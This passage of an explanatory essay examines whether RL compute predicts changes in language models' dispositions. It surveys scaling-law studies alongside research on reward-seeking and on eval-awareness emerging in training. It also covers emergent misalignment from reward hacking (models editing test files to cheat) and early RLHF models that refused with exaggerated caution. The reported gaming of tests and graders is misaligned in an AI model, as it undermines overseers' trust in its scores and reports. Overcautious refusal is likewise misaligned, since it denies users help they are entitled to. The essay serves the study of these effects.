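In December 2026, vigji published an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, whose developers have released checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This is a reason to doubt that all large RL runs produce reward-seeking, but only weak evidence against the result for o3. Højmark and colleagues had revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that it never fully absorbed the invented beliefs. Olmo 3 and o3 also went through different RL runs.

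RLVR did change another disposition in the Olmo 3 family. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) measured how often the models' written reasoning mentions that they may be in a test. On five safety benchmarks, the rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose sharply in SFT, fell almost to zero in DPO and rose again in RLVR.

Two 32-billion-parameter versions of the model had the same pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL data, but the later one received about three more weeks of RLVR. Its mentions of being tested were roughly twice as frequent. Here the additional RL compute coincided with a large change in a trait that math and programming rewards don't measure.

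The finding also makes it harder to show that other dispositions stayed the same. Researchers at the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models' awareness of being tested inflates their safety scores. If RL makes a model both less safe and better at recognizing safety tests, the two changes could cancel out in its scores.

### Learning to cheat on realistic programming tasks

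In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious side effect of RL, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in unrelated tests. The researchers started with a pretrained model, introduced it to ways of cheating through either synthetic documents or its prompt, and then used RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, from UK AISI, describes and partly reproduces the experiment.

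Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by altering the tests that check a program. Anthropic's experiment rewarded only programming, so anyone who assumed that RL affects only the tasks in its prompts would have expected other behavior to stay the same.

UK AISI tried to reproduce the effect with open models, without knowing the details of Anthropic's training, and found some broad misalignment. The worst individual examples came from models that had learned about cheating from their prompts, but some of the models trained on synthetic documents were misaligned more often overall. One of the most misaligned was an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters, so the effect does not require a model or budget as large as those of leading companies.

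Such effects vary widely in strength. Redwood Research trained two models with RL on programming tasks, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their measure of reward-seeking to both models. For one feature of coding style, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. In OpenAI's experiment, the cheating o3-mini model showed no misalignment on the main test.

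How the model interprets cheating also seems to matter. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. The model can then earn the same rewards for the same actions, with nearly the same compute, but the harmful effects on its other behavior tend to be smaller, though the method doesn't always prevent them. Similarly, training on insecure code caused broad misalignment only when the user hadn't asked for insecure code.

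### Which dispositions seem sheltered

A large RL run is most likely to leave unchanged the dispositions that its tasks neither bring out nor reward. If the run consists of math problems, these probably include the model's stance on abortion and may include many of its cognitive biases. This is mostly an inference from how RL works and from small experiments with other kinds of post-training. Neither the study of stances nor the study of biases tested models before and after a large RLVR run.

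Dispositions that help on many kinds of task are much more likely to change. These include attention to the grader and probably persistence in finishing a task. Willingness to admit ignorance also seems to be at risk, because Run B's checking program gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 on average and admitting ignorance scores 0. Every problem that the model can't reliably solve therefore pushes it toward guessing, and it may start to guess on other kinds of task too.

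Traits that the reward ignores can also change. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studies the strange, seemingly nonsensical language that sometimes appears in models' written reasoning. Koller proves that RLVR, unlike SFT, permits unlimited drift of this kind, and finds in experiments that the drift arises when RLVR trains a model on reasoning tasks the base model can't already do. Koller also proves that developers can't restrict the drift without restricting the expected reward.

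The number of successes may be part of the reason. The choice between "we" and "I" barely moved in the calculation for Run B because chance correlations are tiny when thousands of rollouts succeed and thousands fail. On very hard problems, only four rollouts in a step might succeed. There is a one-in-eight chance that all four use the same pronoun, and the update would then strongly favor that pronoun even though it had nothing to do with their success. A run that spends most of its compute on problems the model can barely solve could accumulate many of these chance shifts.

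Researchers don't yet know how many dispositions change in a large run. If they picked 20 at random, measured each perfectly and found no change, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of all dispositions had changed. In practice, they choose dispositions they suspect have changed or can easily measure, so their findings are even weaker evidence about the rest. Measurement is also difficult because, as the o3 study shows, the rate at which a model breaks its promises can look stable while its reasons for keeping them change.

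## Where compute does predict how far training moves a model

For a given model and RL recipe, more compute reliably increases reward, often along a curve smooth enough to forecast. These curves are the best evidence for treating compute as a measure of optimization pressure.

### Reward against compute in one recipe

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how RL results grow with compute. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. They then fitted this curve:

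R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

Here C is the RL compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and R_max is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to R_max, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

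Suppose Run B follows such a curve with a ceiling of 90%, a b of 1 and a C_mid equal to a quarter of its compute. The pass rate rises from 40% to 65% in the first quarter of the run and reaches 80% at the end. It would reach 84% with twice the compute and 89% with ten times the compute. So even where compute predicts the result, the two are far from proportional.

Large developers see similar regularity. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's success rate on its training tasks grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. The middle of Khatri and colleagues' curve is also roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

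The choice of measure affects how smooth the curve is. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games. Forecasts based on the average score were poor, but forecasts based on a rating from simulated contests between agents were good at up to 100 times the compute. Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment.

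### Changes to the recipe

The curve applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, and its constants depend on the recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that some recipe choices moved the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, because it reduced small mismatches between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. Using 32-bit numbers there hardly changes the number of FLOP. A different update formula, larger batches and longer rollouts also raised the ceiling considerably.

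Other choices mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. These included how the recipe averages over tokens and rescales rewards, and whether some chips generate new rollouts while others train on earlier ones. Repeated runs of one recipe gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other, so the 9-point gain from higher precision was well beyond chance.

The effects also depend on each other. Once the researchers had combined the best choices into one recipe, returning any single choice to its old setting usually changed the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling very little. Some recipes that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. Larger batches and longer rollouts, for example, slowed early progress but eventually gave better results. Two runs with equal compute can therefore differ in reward, and which one is ahead can depend on how much compute both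 have used.

Model size also matters. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that larger models learned more efficiently, although the advantage leveled off as size increased.

### Reward and distance in early RLHF

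In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. As training moved the models away from their initial policies, the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL distance.

They explained this by considering training that shifts the policy's probabilities by a small amount ε. The initial policy was not already at a peak of the reward, so the reward changes in proportion to ε. KL distance is at its minimum when the two policies are equal, so it has no term proportional to ε and grows with ε². The change in reward is therefore proportional to √KL. The researchers took the straight lines as a sign that most of their training stayed in this range of small changes.

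This is the best case for using compute as a proxy. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of RL steps. Bai and colleagues used a penalty so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary. If KL grew the same way in their runs, √KL and the reward both grew in proportion to the number of steps. For rollouts of constant length, compute would then track both the distance the model moved and the reward it gained.

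When the same reward model trained and scored models of different sizes, their lines for reward against √KL were roughly parallel, so a given increase in √KL came with about the same increase in reward. But processing a token takes about 4,000 times as many FLOP in the largest model as in the smallest. KL distance was therefore a much better scale than compute for comparing the models, though the smallest ones were unstable in training.

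### A joint law for pretraining and RL

Most scaling studies start from a finished base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both pretraining and post-training, using chess to keep the cost down. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a solution only if every move was correct.

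From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they derived a law of this form:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the RL compute. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, so f(L) is R when C equals C_ref. g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C.

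Models with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 depending on the reference amount. The gain per tenfold increase was larger for models pretrained on more tokens. The same pattern held across 14 checkpoints in a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on math. The researchers regard the relation for g as a local trend because it broke down when strong models solved nearly all the easy puzzles.

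Compute share does not appear in this law. If a developer pretrains a model for longer and then applies the same amount of RL, the share falls, but the RL would change the model more because each tenfold increase in RL compute has a larger effect.

The law also suggests why RL's share of compute has risen. Shen and colleagues looked for the split of a fixed budget between pretraining and RL that solved the most puzzles. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL grew from 5% of total compute at small budgets to 32% at large ones. In the fitted law, the best share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. A developer whose only goal remains better puzzle-solving should therefore raise RL's share as the budget grows, because pretraining brings diminishing returns. The increase need not involve any new aim for the model's behavior.

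The best division of compute between pretraining and RL depends on what the developer measures. When the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL helped the larger models very little, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

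### Diminishing returns in small language models

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 100 language models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters from scratch. To study RL compute, it trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 1 to 32 passes over 100,000 math problems. Accuracy with a single answer peaked at around 8 to 16 passes and then leveled off. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell substantially after only 4 passes. But among problems solved at least once, the proportion of correct attempts kept rising.

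Three measures of the same skill therefore changed in different ways as compute increased within a single run. Someone who knew only that one model had received 32 passes and another 8 could say that the first was more consistent, but not that it could solve more problems.

Adding new problems helped for longer than repeating old ones, up to about 150,000 to 200,000 problems. At 350,000 and 400,000, the extra compute made the models much worse, even at the task they were rewarded for, because they had started writing answers too long for their context windows.

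The same RL stage could also help or harm a model depending on its earlier training data. Without additional pretraining on mathematical text, RL sometimes lowered accuracy when the researchers drew 16 answers and took the most common one. RL's benefit grew as the amount of this text increased.

### How much compute a capability gain takes

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates the returns to RL compute from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. In the o1 chart, 100 times as much RL compute raised the score on AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times as much compute when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the RL rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. In a later chart, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold across the two models,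 which fits this estimate.

Ord also made a rougher comparison with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord estimated that a similar jump in ability through RL alone would take a million times as much RL compute. Developers had still gained a lot from relatively little RL compute because RL had started from such a small base. If these estimates are even roughly right, a FLOP of RL and a FLOP of pretraining are not interchangeable, but compute share counts them equally.

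Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the 10,000-fold figure should be taken with "a grain of salt". OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original chart, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch AI pointed out that the best recipe in Khatri and colleagues' study improved more than twice as steeply as a standard one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

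At Ord's rate, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 15 points, so a 60-point gain takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. At twice that slope, it takes two, or 100 times the compute. OpenAI's models have improved greatly since Ord wrote, but their pretraining loss has also fallen, so the improvement doesn't show how much RL contributed.

Both sides agree that much of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning well. A benchmark gain after RL therefore comes partly from a change in the model and partly from the extra compute used each time it runs. The slope of the score against training compute doesn't separate these two effects.

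### Behavior outside the reward

None of these curves predicts a change in honesty, flattery or political views, and they don't reliably predict other abilities either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two RL runs on a Qwen model, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were accurate for math but much less reliable for programming and planning.

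They also trained a Gemma model on the same 48,000 math problems, with the same number of steps and rollouts. Both models improved at math, but on many tasks outside math, one got better and the other got worse. The amount of RL was nearly the same for both, so it could not have predicted which one would improve.

Progress on separate but related benchmarks can also stall early while the pass rate keeps rising on problems like those in training, as happened in Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs.

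RLHF can overshoot on one rewarded trait and undershoot on another in the same run, and the run's total compute would not show the imbalance. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early models responded to any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness, probably because refusing is easier to learn than helping. They partly corrected this by increasing the proportion of prompts that called for help.

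A smooth reward curve covers little of what training changes in a model, as Meta's report on Muse Spark shows. Apollo Research found that a version of the model close to release recognized tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta gives no curve for this trait, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it grew with RL compute, appeared early or came from another stage of training.

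### The changing denominator

All the scaling laws above use the absolute amount of RL compute. Compute share divides that amount by pretraining compute, which can change while the RL stage stays the same.

Suppose the developer pretrains the example base model on 100 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, then repeats Run B with the same number of rollouts and updates.

| | Original model | Ten times the pretraining |
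|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Run B's compute | 1.28 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.28 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Rollouts | 160 million | 160 million |
| Updates | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Most bits the rewards can carry | 160 million | 160 million |
| Compute share | 21% | 2% |

The share falls by a factor of ten even though the developer does the same amount of RL. To bring the share back to 21%, the developer would have to generate 1.6 billion rollouts. On the curve assumed for Run B earlier, that much RL would have raised the original model's pass rate from 80% to only 89%.

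For a fixed recipe, the share is really a ratio of token counts. Run B uses 10 FLOP per parameter for each rollout token, and pretraining uses 6 for each token of text, so the share is

(10 × rollout tokens) / (6 × pretraining tokens)

The number of parameters cancels out of the post-training compute share, so a model ten times as large would have the same share if it trained on the same number of tokens at each stage, even though larger models tend to gain more from RL.

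The extra pretraining could change how the model responds to RL. A better base model would probably start with a higher pass rate and have less room to improve. But Shen and colleagues found that RL worked faster on models with more pretraining, and Qi and colleagues cite evidence that very long pretraining makes models more sensitive to later updates and more likely to forget. None of these effects is a reason to expect RL to push the model only a tenth as hard.

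Qi and colleagues' results come close to a real version of this example. They applied the same SFT and RL stages to 1-billion-parameter models that had seen 80, 160 or 320 billion tokens of general text. RL raised single-answer math accuracy by 5.9, 4.7 and 6.0 percentage points, respectively. All three models also saw 50 billion tokens of additional pretraining, most of it mathematical. With those tokens included, the model with the most pretraining had an RL compute share only about a third as large as the model with the least, if their rollouts were equally long, but RL improved both models' accuracy by nearly the same amount.

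### When a compute figure is useful evidence

Compute is most informative when comparing checkpoints of one run. The base model, data and algorithm are the same, so the later checkpoint has had more updates. Compute share works as well here, because every checkpoint has the same denominator. It also works fairly well for two models built on the same base with similar recipes, such as Cursor's Composer 1 and 1.5.

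Even then, more compute is mainly a reason to test the model again. The extra weeks of RL on Olmo 3, for example, were a good reason to look for changes, but no one could have predicted from the compute alone that the model would more often mention being tested.

A run's compute budget also limits how many rollouts it can have used. Generating a rollout and making one update on it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. For a 10-billion-parameter model with 8,000-token rollouts, Run B's budget was enough for at most 200 million rollouts. A pass/fail reward gives at most one bit per rollout, so the model could have received at most 200 million bits from its rewards.

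This limit can rule out some explanations for what a model does. Run A's budget, spent on RL instead of SFT, would be enough for only about 230 such rollouts. An RL run that small would be very unlikely to find and directly reward a behavior that the base model showed once in a million responses. SFT on the same budget could easily teach that behavior, because the developer can put it in every example. To draw this kind of conclusion from a FLOP count, an outsider therefore has to know the training method and roughly how long the rollouts were.
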